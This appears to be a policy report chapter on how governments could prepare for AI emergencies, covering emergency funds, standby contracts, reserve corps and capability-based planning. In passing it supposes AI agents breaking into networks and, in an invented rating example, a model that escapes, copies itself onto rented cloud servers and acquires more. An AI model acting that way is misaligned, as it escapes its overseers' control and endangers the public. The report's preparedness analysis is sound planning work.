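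The harm test is not hard to meet, since likely harm to "public confidence" is enough. The attacks in nine states would probably have passed it, especially as boil-water notices directly affect public health. That left the Secretary with a choice to make under the resources test.

Divided among 30 Minnesota systems, the fund's $99.75 million would come to about $3.3 million each, far more than they needed. But the country has around 50,000 plants that serve homes all year, and each would get only about $2,000. A Secretary who expects a worse attack later therefore has some reason to save the money. In the Change Healthcare case, by contrast, the fund was tiny compared with the losses, and Medicare could supply far more.

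Politics may have discouraged a declaration, but the evidence is circumstantial. Intelligence officials suspected Iran, while Trump blamed Minnesota's "grossly incompetent" government. A declaration would have required a member of his cabinet to tell Congress that the incident was serious, that existing resources were inadequate and, if known, who was responsible. No official has cited politics as a reason. Trump's stance also can't explain why the money went unused under the previous administration, though any Secretary may dislike certifying that the department lacks the resources it needs.

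Paperwork may have slowed use of the fund at first. In November 2022 the budget office barred the department from committing the 2023 instalment until five business days after it submitted a final plan for running the fund, according to OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2022). The approvals for fiscal 2026 have no such condition.

None of these explanations accounts for the lack of spending on preparation. The statute lets the Secretary use the fund before any declaration to arrange extra help, including standby contracts with private incident responders. This requires no finding of harm, public notice or statement about Iran. Yet the first three instalments were still entirely unspent in the autumn of 2025. CISA may have paid for such contracts from its ordinary budget, or officials may have seen the fund only as money for a catastrophe. Either way, officials had not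 used the part of the law that would do most to speed up the response on the first day of an AI incident.

They have less than two years left to do so. Under the U.S. Code, the money is available until 30 September 2028, and the Secretary's powers, including the power to declare an incident, expire about six weeks later, on 15 November. Unless Congress extends these dates, any money left in the fund will lapse before those powers expire. The infrastructure law supplied instalments only up to fiscal 2026, so any further money needs a new appropriation.

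## What standby contracts deliver in an emergency

A government that opens an emergency fund still has to hire someone to do the work. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security can use its cyber fund to sign contracts with incident responders before an attack, though there is no sign that it has. Signing early saves time only if the contract requires the supplier to send capable people quickly.

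### Paying for readiness

Under a standby contract, the buyer usually pays a retainer or guarantees a minimum order to keep the supplier available, then pays agreed hourly or daily rates for any work. In an emergency, the buyer issues a task order that states the job and a spending limit. The contract should also set a response time and define what counts as a response. A firm that promises to respond within four hours may mean that somebody will return a call, that analysts will start work remotely or that a team will arrive.

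Suppliers can promise the same people to several buyers. Suppose a firm has 40 responders and has promised ten to each of 12 clients, so it runs short if more than four call in the same month. If each client has a 5 per cent chance of calling in a given month, and the calls are independent, the firm will run short less than once in 5,000 months. If attackers find a flaw that all 12 clients share, and each then has an even chance of calling, it will run short about 81 per cent of the time. A buyer worried about AI agents attacking many targets at once should therefore ask how many other clients are paying for the same staff.

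A penalty for failing to turn up helps only if it is large enough. Suppose it costs the firm $600,000 a year to keep ten people free, and the buyer has a 20 per cent chance of needing them in any year. Leaving its reputation aside, the firm saves money by not keeping them free unless the penalty exceeds $3 million (600,000/0.2), and few firms would sign such a contract. Two unannounced drills a year, with the same penalty for failing a drill as for failing a real call, raise the expected number of call-outs to 2.2 a year and cut the necessary penalty to about $273,000. Drills also let the buyer see whether the people who turn up can do the job.

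### FEMA's advance contracts

After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress required FEMA to set up contracts for goods and services before disasters happen. In 2017, Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria and the California wildfires affected 47 million people. According to GAO's *2017 Disaster Contracting* (2018), FEMA and the Army Corps of Engineers used advance contracts for $4.5 billion of goods and services after those disasters.

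FEMA also had to buy a lot that it had not arranged beforehand. GAO's *Disaster Contracting* reports that FEMA committed about $2.9 billion through advance contracts and $1.6 billion through contracts made after the disasters struck, so advance contracts made up roughly 64 per cent of the total. That is a respectable share for such a bad year, but it doesn't measure how fast or how well the suppliers delivered.

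Some of the problems were administrative. GAO found that FEMA's guidance on when to use advance contracts was unclear. FEMA also gave inconsistent information to states and localities, which needed its help to set up their own advance contracts. *Senate Report 116-84* describes a 2019 bill to write nine of GAO's recommendations into law, including a clearer strategy and earlier planning of purchases. A similar problem could arise in an AI incident if the managers of a small hospital had never heard of the federal contract meant to help them.

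Speed also makes overcharging harder to catch. Debris removal can start soon after a storm if the contractor is already in place, but a later GAO review found that FEMA was poorly placed to spot new kinds of fraud and waste in that work, according to HSToday's *FEMA and Army Corps Face Scrutiny Over Disaster Contracting and Recovery Readiness*. Debris can be weighed, but an official without technical training would find it harder to tell whether a forensic firm needed 200 hours or 2,000 to search a network. An agency that retains such firms therefore also needs someone who can check their bills.

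### The vaccine plant in Baltimore

The United States has also paid a company to keep a factory ready. In 2012 the federal health department chose Emergent BioSolutions, a Maryland drug maker, for a programme meant to guarantee vaccine production in a pandemic, and committed about $163 million to the company's expansion in Baltimore. In 2020 the department placed an order of about $628 million, most of it to reserve production space for COVID-19 vaccines.

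The Baltimore plant made ingredients for both the Johnson & Johnson and the AstraZeneca vaccines. In early 2021, material from the AstraZeneca vaccine contaminated a Johnson & Johnson batch, spoiling up to 15 million doses. Production stopped that April while regulators examined the plant, and the government ended the contract in November 2021. House investigators reported in 2022 that quality failures at the company had led to the loss of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine in all.

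Federal inspectors found problems with staff training and quality control at the plant in April 2020, and two months later an official in the government's vaccine programme warned that the company would need close monitoring. The government went ahead because it had few alternatives, and having already paid for the plant probably made it harder to abandon.

The reservation fees secured a building and equipment, but making usable vaccine also took trained workers and clean procedures. Nobody had shown that the plant could make two vaccines at scale without mixing them up. Untested capacity may not exist, and this is also true of a list of forensic analysts. A useful test would give a contractor a copy of a compromised network, several thousand log entries left by AI agents and one day to establish what the agents had reached. The buyer should insist that the people named in the contract take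 the test, because the firm's best analysts may be working for other clients during an emergency.

### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve is a set of standby contracts with private security firms, created under the European Union's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs it. According to ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026), the agency drew on years of experience with a similar scheme, the Cybersecurity Support Action. The European Commission is providing €36 million over three years, or about €440,000 a year for each of the 27 member states if shared equally.

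By June 2026 ENISA had chosen 45 providers through 28 procurement procedures, according to Lagonsin's *S2GRUPO joins EU cyber reserve for Ireland response* (2026). Providers must show relevant experience, supply security-cleared staff where a country requires them, and work in the languages their clients need. They must also pass a check on who owns and controls them, according to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*.

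Under the Act, a hospital under attack cannot request help from the Reserve itself. The request must come from a country's cyber-crisis authority or national incident-response team, from the team that protects the EU's own institutions, or from certain countries outside the EU. The applicant must already have taken all appropriate steps to limit the damage, and must describe the likely impact and the help it needs. The victim must belong to a sector that EU law treats as critical, such as health or energy. A company that only trains AI models might not qualify, but a hospital that its AI agents broke into would.

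ENISA must decide on a member state's request within 48 hours, but the Act requires only that providers be able to start "within a short timeframe". The provider and the national authority also need an agreement that covers liability, and ENISA prepares templates for this. If several countries ask at once, ENISA weighs the severity of each incident, the importance of the victim and the risk of the attack spreading across borders. These criteria are sensible for a wave of attacks by AI agents, but officials would have to apply them in the first hours, when they know least about the damage.

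For the Polish contract, ENISA received three tenders and signed with two of the bidders on 31 March 2026, for 16 months with two possible renewals (ENISA, 2026). The ceiling is €900,000, which also covers work under the older Support Action. At the $500 an hour assumed earlier, forty specialists working twelve-hour days would use that up in about four days. ENISA has also sought three firms to serve nine member states for up to €18 million over four years, or up to €2 million per country on average.

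ENISA ranked the two Polish winners in advance and can place orders without holding another competition. This saves time in an emergency, but ENISA may miss a lower price on each job.

Paying firms to wait is politically awkward in a year with few incidents. The Act therefore lets governments convert unused response services into preparedness work such as exercises and training, on terms that each provider must set out in its tender. The buyer gets something for its money, and the responders can learn their clients' systems before an attack. But hours spent on training are not available for a later attack, so a government that expects several incidents a year should keep some hours in reserve.

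There appears to be no public report of a live activation. In June 2026 the Reserve was included for the first time in Cyber Europe, a large EU exercise that simulated attacks on ports and railways. ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026) says players were expected to follow the procedure for activating the Reserve, but it gives no response times, and the evaluation was still to come. Activations could also happen without the public knowing, because countries that receive help must report on it to EU bodies and other governments within two months but need not tell the public.

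Countries outside the EU have joined in stages. Moldova became eligible in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *Council Implementing Decision authorising support from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve for Moldova* (2026), and the authorisation has to be renewed every year. Ukraine followed in June 2026, according to the Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026). The Record's *EU grants Ukraine access to cybersecurity reserve for major attacks* quotes a Ukrainian security official as saying the country could request forensic and recovery help when an attack exceeded its own teams' capacity. ENISA published the result of its tender for services to the two countries on 19 June 2026, 11 months after Moldova became eligible. Unless another contract covered Moldova in the meantime, no firm was assigned to help it for most of its first year of eligibility.

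### Four American routes and an attack that lasts hours

*Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, 2025) identifies four ways the US government could use contracts to bring in outside experts during an AI crisis.

The simplest option is to wait for the crisis and then use the exception in federal procurement rules for "unusual and compelling urgency". The agency can then skip full competition and does not have to advertise the work. A losing bidder's protest would often suspend a contract, but it does not suspend one awarded this way. The agency still has to find a capable supplier and agree terms while the attack continues.

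An agency can also redirect people who already work for it under another contract. They have already passed background checks and can use government systems. One expert told O'Brien and colleagues that many contracts, especially in intelligence, let the agency change the work if its mission requires it. The agency needs to know beforehand which contracts allow this and which specialists they cover. Alliant 2, a large government-wide technology contract, includes AI but seems aimed at modernising everyday computer systems, so its suppliers may not have people who can investigate a model that has escaped its limits.

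A third possibility is a new IDIQ contract, which fixes the terms and a minimum purchase but leaves the amount and timing of later orders open. The government can sign with several firms, which then compete for each task order. Setting one up generally takes several months or more. Experts interviewed for the report estimated that, once the contract exists, an agency could issue and finalise an order within weeks, or one to two months at worst.

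Other transaction agreements lie outside the main procurement rules, and the government used them widely to develop COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. They are meant for research and prototypes, so an agency could use one to build a new tool for tracing AI agents but probably not to hire analysts alone. The Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, has no general power to sign them. O'Brien and colleagues also cite a GAO warning that these agreements can take longer to negotiate than ordinary contracts because many of the terms are not fixed in advance.

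| Route | Preparation | Speed once an incident begins | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency exception | None required | No estimate; the agency must still find a supplier | Nobody has vetted or tested the team |
| Redirected contract | Find out which contracts allow it | No estimate, but staff are already at work | Existing contracts may lack AI incident skills |
| New IDIQ contract | Several months or more | Weeks, or up to two months | Few firms may be able to compete |
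| Other transaction agreement | Detailed negotiation | Depends on the agreement | Intended for research and prototypes |

All of these estimates are too long for an attack that unfolds in hours. If an order takes two weeks, the victim has to isolate its machines, preserve evidence and warn others without help. A slow contract can still be useful for patching and restoring services, which can take months, but it can't cover the first day.

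To have a team on call, the agency would have to place an order before the incident. It could pay a small retainer and authorise a duty officer to call out the team by telephone, up to a spending ceiling, much as a Coast Guard officer can hire clean-up crews after an oil spill. O'Brien and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, "zero-hour" contracts under which experts complete their checks in advance and bill only for the hours they work. But a firm that isn't paid for waiting has little reason to keep those experts free. A paid retainer that specifies a response time would be more reliable, and its cost would be modest if it covered only the first team.

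The duty officer would also need to know what the contractor's team may decide. Federal rules reserve "inherently governmental" decisions for officials, so a contractor can recommend isolating a data centre and carry out the work, but cannot exercise the government's authority to order it or direct federal employees. An agency needs enough expertise of its own to question the contractor's advice, and at least one official with authority who can be reached at night. If the work is classified, the contractor's staff also need security clearances, which can take months.

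The contract should cover equipment as well as people, including the computing power and self-hosted model that Hugging Face's defenders needed. The EU Act already requires Reserve providers to have the hardware and software needed for the service they offer. A buyer could test the computing power and the model during drills. It could also ask developers to agree in advance on how verified responders would get access to commercial models with fewer restrictions, because responders might otherwise spend the first day proving their identity to a company's support desk.

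### When the supplier has ties to the developer

A developer whose model causes an incident has the most to lose from an unfavourable finding. The response would be slower without the developer's experts, but if they ran the investigation, the company would be judging its own conduct.

US rules on organisational conflicts of interest are meant to stop a contractor from gaining an unfair advantage in later contracts. The EU Act goes further in one respect by requiring a provider to prove that its governing structure is unlikely to compromise its impartiality or cause conflicts. Neither was written for an incident that the expert's employer may have caused. O'Brien and colleagues note that the personal conflict rules for federal employees generally don't apply to contractors' staff. An analyst who owned shares in the developer might therefore be free to work on the case unless the contract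 required disclosure.

Independent firms can also have ties to AI developers. Some of the small research groups that know frontier models best already test them for the developers, and a security firm may have a developer as one of its largest clients. If a government has two firms on call, and each independently has an even chance of such a tie, there is a one-in-four chance that both have a conflict of interest. With four firms, the chance that all of them do falls to about 6 per cent. In a field this small, the ties probably aren't independent, so adding firms from other countries or from outside the AI industry may help more than adding another with the same clients.

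A practical answer is to divide the work. The developer's engineers would stop the agents, hand over records and explain how the model works. A firm with no recent business from the developer would check that the agents had stopped and find out what they had done, and a government official would decide when the agents could run again. These duties, and a duty on the developer to preserve its records, should be put in writing before an incident. The government should not pay the developer its usual consulting rates for this help, because a company should not earn money from dealing with an incident its own model caused.

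## Reserve corps and permanent staff for AI emergencies

A government can contract with a firm for help, but if it wants an outside expert on its own team, it generally has to employ that person, permanently or for the length of the emergency. In the United States, short-term hiring depends on rules that Congress and officials wrote for other purposes, and on security checks that can outlast the emergency.

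### Where the experts work

*Building AI Surge Capacity* is a joint project of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI. In it, O'Brien and colleagues ask whether the government could bring in AI specialists within days or weeks. They first surveyed practitioners about crises that might happen in the next two to five years, then kept seven that were plausible, clearly a federal responsibility and easier to handle with AI specialists. They also interviewed officials and outside experts about where such specialists work, and compared federal hiring laws by speed, eligibility, pay and permitted work.

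They sort the specialists into eight groups:

- Foundational research and safety engineering: understanding and controlling how models behave.
- Model evaluation and red-teaming: testing what a model can do and attacking it to find weaknesses.
- Multi-agent interactions: working out what happens when several AI systems affect one another.
- Engineering and hardware: monitoring the use of computing power and shutting systems down.
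- Adversarial defence: protecting model weights and removing hidden backdoors.
- Application security: stopping users and outsiders from tricking a model into misbehaving.
- Data integrity and forensics: tracing contaminated or sensitive training data.
- Systems safety and governance: checking a model's security controls against standards.

The experts needed depend on the incident. If hackers stole a model that could help design biological agents, O'Brien and colleagues would call on evaluators and adversarial-defence specialists. If an agent escaped from a test and copied itself across the internet, they would call on evaluators, plus experts in safety engineering, hardware and multi-agent behaviour. They don't include ordinary cyber-incident responders, whom they expect other teams to supply.

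Most of these specialists work outside government. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the main federal centre for testing AI models had just over 20 staff in 2025, while leading AI companies employed hundreds of safety and security researchers. The Department of Homeland Security had hired about 50 AI specialists in 2024, but some had already left. The comparison is rough because companies are reluctant to disclose whom they employ, but better data would probably not reverse it.

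Staff at federally funded research centres such as RAND and MITRE are the easiest outsiders to call on, because many already have security clearances. But these centres cannot cover every skill. Interviewees said that people who know both AI and a second field, such as cybersecurity or biology, are very rare. Citizenship narrows the choice further, because only US citizens can get a full clearance and 59 per cent of the AI-related doctorates that US universities awarded in 2022 went to non-citizens.

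### Three ways to hire someone for a few weeks

Federal agencies ordinarily have to examine and rank applicants before hiring. Three hiring routes avoid this step, but O'Brien and colleagues found that even these routinely take three to six months.

| | Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Expert or consultant appointment | Schedule A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres, after 90 days in the job | Anyone with the expertise, including company staff | Usually anyone, though one category is only for academics |
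| Permitted work | Most work, including leading projects, but not supervising federal employees | The same, except for work that the agency's regular staff do | Depends on the category, but can overlap with regular staff's work |
| Pay | The agency and the employer agree who pays | Up to about $163,000 a year in 2025, or nothing if the expert waives it | Federal pay scale, all at the government's expense |
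| Time to hire | Three to six months, sometimes a year | Can be quick, but internal reviews cause delays | Usually weeks or months |
| Length of service | Two years, plus one extension of up to two more | No limit if the expert works only as needed | 30 to 60 days for a critical need, longer in other categories |

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act suits a nonprofit such as METR, which tests AI models, but it excludes everyone employed by Anthropic or Google. An assignment under the Act can be very cheap, because the expert's employer may agree to keep paying the salary. The employer can also end the assignment at any time. Federal guidance suggests 30 days' notice where possible, but a university whose own network was breached could recall its researcher on the second day of a national emergency. One expert told O'Brien and colleagues that academics can struggle to get leave for this kind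 of service even in ordinary times.

Company staff can be appointed as experts or consultants, but the ban on appointees doing regular employees' work could cause problems. For example, if the government's testing centre wanted an outsider to test a stolen model, a cautious reviewer might narrow the job or refuse to approve it because the centre's own staff test models every day. The agency's lawyers would do better to settle whether such work is allowed before a theft happens.

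Schedule A is a collection of exceptions to normal hiring. The exception for a "critical hiring need" is the most useful in an emergency, and O'Brien and colleagues think an agency might be able to use it within days or a couple of weeks. It allows 30 days of work and one 30-day extension, which would cover the first investigation but not months of patching. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal hiring policy, can create a new Schedule A category without Congress, so a category for AI emergencies is probably the quickest legal reform.

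None of the three routes would reliably put a new person to work on the first day of an incident. But all of them allow as-needed work, so an agency can appoint people now, complete the paperwork and leave them in their usual jobs until it needs them. Appointing people early matters more than the choice of route, because the months of delay then pass before the incident.

### The 130-day limit, company shares and clearances

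An agency can designate an employee as a special government employee if it expects that person to work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. If an emergency unexpectedly runs longer, the person keeps the status for the rest of that period. Filling one post every day for a year would take about three such people (365/130 ≈ 2.8).

Special government employees can keep drawing their usual salary while they serve, which is the arrangement's main attraction. The criminal law on conflicts of interest still bars them from working on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or their employer's. Many AI company staff are paid partly in shares or options, which can create a conflict as soon as the company grants them, even if the employee cannot sell them for years.

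Engineers from rivals of the developer responsible for an incident can also have a conflict of interest, because they might gain from a harsh finding. Few company engineers would sell their shares for two weeks of public service, and agencies grant waivers case by case. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping such people away from sensitive information and decisions. For example, an agency could let a rival's engineer search for copies of an escaped agent but have somebody else investigate who was to blame. The agency should decide how to divide these tasks in advance, since its ethics lawyers will have little time after an agent escapes.

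A Secret clearance usually takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most tightly controlled intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. An interim clearance can save several months, but some agencies restrict its holders so heavily that they can do little. Someone with a full clearance may still wait weeks or months for a second agency to accept it. Past drug use can also disqualify candidates, and standards differ between agencies.

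The backlog affects permanent recruitment too. CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, had roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance as it tried to rebuild its workforce, according to its chief (DiMolfetta, 2026).

O'Brien and colleagues want to clear specialists in advance because nobody can predict which incidents will involve classified information. That makes sense for a core group, but requiring clearance for everyone would be a mistake. The logs that Hugging Face's defenders had to analyse in July 2026 belonged to a private company and were not state secrets. A second, larger group without clearances could do similar work. It could include some non-citizens, since one Schedule A category lets agencies hire them when no qualified citizen is available.

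### Two proposals for a reserve

O'Brien and colleagues' most ambitious recommendation is a national AI reserve corps. A permanent office would recruit specialists, obtain their clearances and check for conflicts of interest. Members would be special government employees who kept their usual jobs. In an emergency, agencies would request people from the office, which would decide where to send them in consultation with the White House. This would help keep agencies from competing for the same few experts.

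Under the proposal, the government would pay reservists at ordinary federal rates during a call-up, or Congress could authorise more. Employers would be encouraged to make up any difference. Reservists would also have legal job protection like that of military reservists, so a company could not dismiss someone for answering a call. A reservist could still decline, though, because colleagues needed help with the same incident.

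Former officials warned that civilian reserves are especially prone to poor coordination because their members come from different institutions and may not know who is in charge. The proposed remedy is joint exercises, perhaps held twice a year alongside AI conferences that many members already attend.

Four bodies could run the corps. The White House would bring prestige, but a new administration might lose interest. The Department of Energy has the national laboratories and experience of working with outside scientists, though emergency response is not its main job. Homeland Security has experience of emergency response, but several researchers at leading AI companies said they would be less willing to join a programme it ran. NIST, the standards agency, has the AI testing centre, whose staff understand the work, but the centre is small and has little crisis experience. One agency could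 also recruit the corps while another commanded it. For example, NIST could choose and train the members and Homeland Security could direct them in a cyber emergency, provided the two had practised the handover.

A second proposal comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to the Trump administration. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) proposes a Tech Force Reserve, based on the US Tech Force that the administration announced in December 2025. The Tech Force places cohorts of 1,000 fellows in federal agencies for one or two years, and more than 35,000 people expressed interest in its first month. Reservists would keep their private-sector jobs and serve for up to 130 days a year. Mahmood suggests that Congress authorise $100 million for the pay and clearances of a Pentagon pilot, and notes that the Pentagon could start a smaller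 pilot under existing law.

Mahmood's reserve is meant mainly to help the Pentagon adopt AI, so its members would do planned work rather than wait for an emergency. They would get to know the department's systems and people, which would make them more useful in a crisis. But planned work also counts toward the 130 days, so someone who had already served 110 would have only 20 left for an emergency.

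Either reserve would be cheap to maintain. Suppose it has 200 members, each clearance costs $5,000, and each member attends ten days of exercises a year. Clearances would cost $1 million at the start. If members were paid the highest salary on the main federal pay scale, which was about $195,000 in 2025, or roughly $750 a working day, pay for the exercises would cost $1.5 million a year. The office, travel and computing would add to this, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

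### What happened when governments called up reserves

FEMA relies heavily on reservists who work only when it deploys them. GAO found that FEMA began fiscal 2022 with about 11,400 disaster staff against a target of 17,670, a gap of 35 per cent. Until Congress passed the Civilian Reservist Emergency Workforce Act in 2022, FEMA's reservists, unlike military reservists, had no right to return to their civilian jobs. An AI reserve that relied on employers' goodwill could face a similar staff shortage.

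When FEMA needs still more people, it can call on the Surge Capacity Force, federal employees who volunteer to leave their normal duties temporarily. More than 1,100 served after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and more than 2,700 during the 2017 hurricanes, when departments other than Homeland Security took part for the first time. O'Brien and colleagues cite the force as a possible model for an AI reserve.

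It supplied large numbers of people, but skills were harder to find. GAO found that at the peak of deployments in October 2017, 54 per cent of FEMA's staff were serving in roles for which they did not hold FEMA's "qualified" title. Many of the volunteers passed through a training centre in Alabama before they reached the disaster area. A few days' training may be enough for someone who will help survivors fill in forms, but it would not teach a capable programmer to trace what hundreds of AI agents did inside a network.

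The health department's disaster medical teams are closer to what an AI emergency would need, because their members already have the skills the work requires. They are doctors, nurses and other health workers who become temporary federal employees, typically for two weeks at a time, and federal law protects their usual jobs. But the department did not have enough members in 2017 and turned to others, including the Pentagon, for help.

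Reserve teams work best when a disaster is local. A nurse from Ohio can go to Puerto Rico after a hurricane because the hospitals in Ohio are undamaged. During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals across the country needed their own nurses at the same time. An AI attack on a flaw in widely used software would be more like the pandemic, because the reservists' employers would be checking their own systems for the same flaw.

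Some states have volunteer reserves for cyberattacks. Michigan set up its Cyber Civilian Corps in 2013, but at first the state could deploy it only if the governor declared an emergency, and apparently that never happened. A town with a ransomware infection needs help long before its governor would declare an emergency. The unused federal cyber fund has a similar problem. Michigan's legislature loosened the rule in 2017. Ohio created a civilian cyber reserve under the head of its National Guard in 2019.

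There are few public figures on how quickly these reserves reach the scene, so the reserves are hard to compare with emergency funds. An AI reserve could avoid this problem by recording how long each call-up takes, as an AI fund should do for its payments.

### How many reservists would come

A reserve can have many more members than will actually turn up. In an invented but plausible example, only 40 of a reserve's 100 AI specialists are available. Thirty work for the developer whose model caused the incident, so conflict-of-interest rules keep them out of the government's team. Another 30 work for other AI and cloud companies, which are busy checking their own systems and release only 10 people. The remaining 40 work for universities, nonprofits and research centres, and 30 of them are free.

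| Employer | On the list | Available |
|---|---|---|
| Developer responsible for the incident | 30 | 0 |
| Other AI and cloud companies | 30 | 10 |
| Universities, nonprofits and research centres | 40 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |

Recruiting 20 people from the other companies would add only about seven responders, while recruiting 20 from the universities, nonprofits and research centres would add 15. The company engineers may still be worth having, because some know things about current models that nobody else does. But the reserve's managers need to count only the number likely to be available.

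Like standby contractors, reserves can double-count people. An analyst may belong to a state cyber corps and a federal reserve while working for a security firm that has promised her time to private clients. The reserve could ask members to declare their other commitments and each employer to state in writing how many people it would release in the same week. Unannounced drills would test those promises, as they would a contractor's.

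### The permanent staff who would direct them

Even 40 willing experts would need someone to tell them which network to examine, who holds the records and what the law allows. They would also need badges, computers and access to government systems, which normally take a few weeks to arrange. Outsiders hired as experts or under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act cannot supervise federal employees, and those hired as experts also cannot make final policy decisions. A reserve therefore needs permanent officials who understand the technical work and have the authority to act on it. If one official can direct eight outsiders, 40 outsiders need at least five officials, and more if the response runs day and night.

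The obvious place to look for those five is the AI testing centre at NIST, which the administration renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was in poor shape in late 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April its director lost the job within days of being hired, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also been acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research.

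Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by the technology news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there. Being closer to the President might help the centre get decisions and money faster, but critics fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings to please the industry. The centre's independence matters in an emergency because responders need to know what a stolen model can do, even if the answer embarrasses a company or the government.

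CISA is far larger than CAISSI but has shrunk quickly. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, had been fired or had quit since President Trump took office. The acting director planned to hire about 300. Democratic members of Congress have asked GAO to find out how the losses affected the agency's work. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes CISA's year-long review of its own capabilities.

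Trump's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million from CISA, which could mean 900 more layoffs, according to *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026). Congress moved in July to restore the agency's funding. If the layoffs went ahead, CISA would have roughly half the staff it had before the cuts began, even after hiring the 300. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that collective action on AI has to include rebuilding the government's expertise.

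The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, based on mid-2025 figures, proposes an enlarged centre called CAISI+ with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, about 7 to 15 times the current budget. Its director would advise the President on AI risks and could call emergency meetings of senior national security officials. Mahmood also wants Congress to establish the existing centre in law and give it more money, so a stronger centre has support from more than one political camp.

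Setting up CAISI+ would cost a further $155 million to $275 million. A large part of the plan is a data centre secure enough to withstand attacks by foreign states. Some tests require a full copy of a model's weights, and if a government investigating a leak kept its copy on a vulnerable machine, the weights could leak again. The memo allows more than 18 months to reach full capacity and suggests using classified computing facilities at the Department of Energy's laboratories in the meantime.

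O'Brien and colleagues support more permanent capacity but doubt that it can replace a reserve. They argue that keeping hundreds of specialists on staff at private-sector salaries would be too expensive, and that current pay limits probably make it impossible. AI also changes so fast that the most up-to-date experts tend to be the people building the newest systems. A reserve lets the government draw on their knowledge without paying them all year.

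The cost objection is stronger for a large team than for a small one. According to Mahmood, the median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000 a year, while federal pay tops out at about $250,000 even for senior executives. At $500,000 each, 300 specialists would cost $150 million a year in salaries, close to the top of the range for CAISI+. Forty would cost $20 million, which is twice CAISI's current budget but small compared with the cost of a serious incident. For a team of forty, the federal pay limit is therefore a bigger obstacle than the total cost. The Office of Personnel Management can already approve higher pay for some critical posts.

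The worry about outdated skills applies more to some jobs than others. A researcher who stops working with new models will soon fall behind, but CAISSI's staff are supposed to test new models as companies produce them. The centre could also exchange staff with universities and companies for a year or two at a time. Knowledge of how to get a court order or reach a hospital's network manager at night goes out of date much more slowly, and few engineers at AI companies have it. Permanent staff are also useful in years without emergencies, when they can run exercises and test models.

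Permanent staff should therefore cover the ordinary workload, and reservists the peaks. In the earlier example, a typical year needed ten experts and a bad one needed 40. A government could employ the ten and plan to call up the other 30, which would require about 75 reservists on the list if only 40 per cent were available. But if it recruited the reservists and let the permanent team shrink to two or three, the remaining staff would spend the first days of an incident explaining the job to newcomers.

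## What scenario studies and exercises find about government readiness

A government can have money, contracts and reserve staff and still respond badly if nobody knows who may use them. Planners look for such gaps by writing scenarios and listing what the government would need in each, or by giving officials an invented crisis and watching what goes wrong.

### Planning without knowing which crisis will come

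Governments usually rank threats by likelihood and harm, then prepare for those at the top. Britain's risk register put an influenza pandemic first from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans did not allow for COVID-19 spreading through people without symptoms. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that AI crises are too unpredictable for this approach. They want governments to ask instead which abilities would help in many different crises, as defence planners already do.

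Their August 2026 pilot covers loss of control over AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each risk, the team used three either-or distinctions, which give eight combinations, and looked for a scenario to fit each combination. For cyberattacks, the distinctions are whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many people have the AI capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval.

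This method makes it harder for one type of threat to dominate the scenarios. In the 2000s, 12 of the 15 scenarios used to draw up a US list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism, which skewed the list. But when several scenarios fitted one combination, Mengesha and colleagues chose the more severe, so their collection leans towards extreme cases.

They define a capability as an action and its target, such as containing a deployed model, and they list 65. For each capability in each scenario, a rater first answers three yes-or-no questions:

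- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for it?
- Deployable: could a competent government use it in time without specific preparation?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it, with no realistic substitute?

The rater then scores effectiveness from 1 (negligible) to 3 (enough to change the course of the crisis). The rater also scores externalities, the downsides of using the capability, from 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (for example, harm that lasts for years). Each scenario also has a severity score from 1 (a national crisis) to 3 (a threat to human survival).

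Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud servers and starts renting more. The table gives an invented rating, based on the pilot's rules, of the ability to cut off the model's computing power.

| Criterion | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Yes | The copies need the servers to run |
| Deployable | No | Officials have no contacts at the cloud companies and no clear power to order a shutdown |
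| Necessary | Yes | Nothing else would stop the copies in time |
| Effectiveness | 3 | Cutting off every copy would end the crisis |
| Externalities | 2 | Other customers would lose service for some days |
| Severity of the scenario | 3 | The model could threaten human survival |

A capability counts as "no-regret" in a scenario if it is applicable and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for externalities. The shutdown passes this test and the "worst-case" test, which requires that the capability is necessary, its effectiveness score is at least 2 and the severity score is 3.

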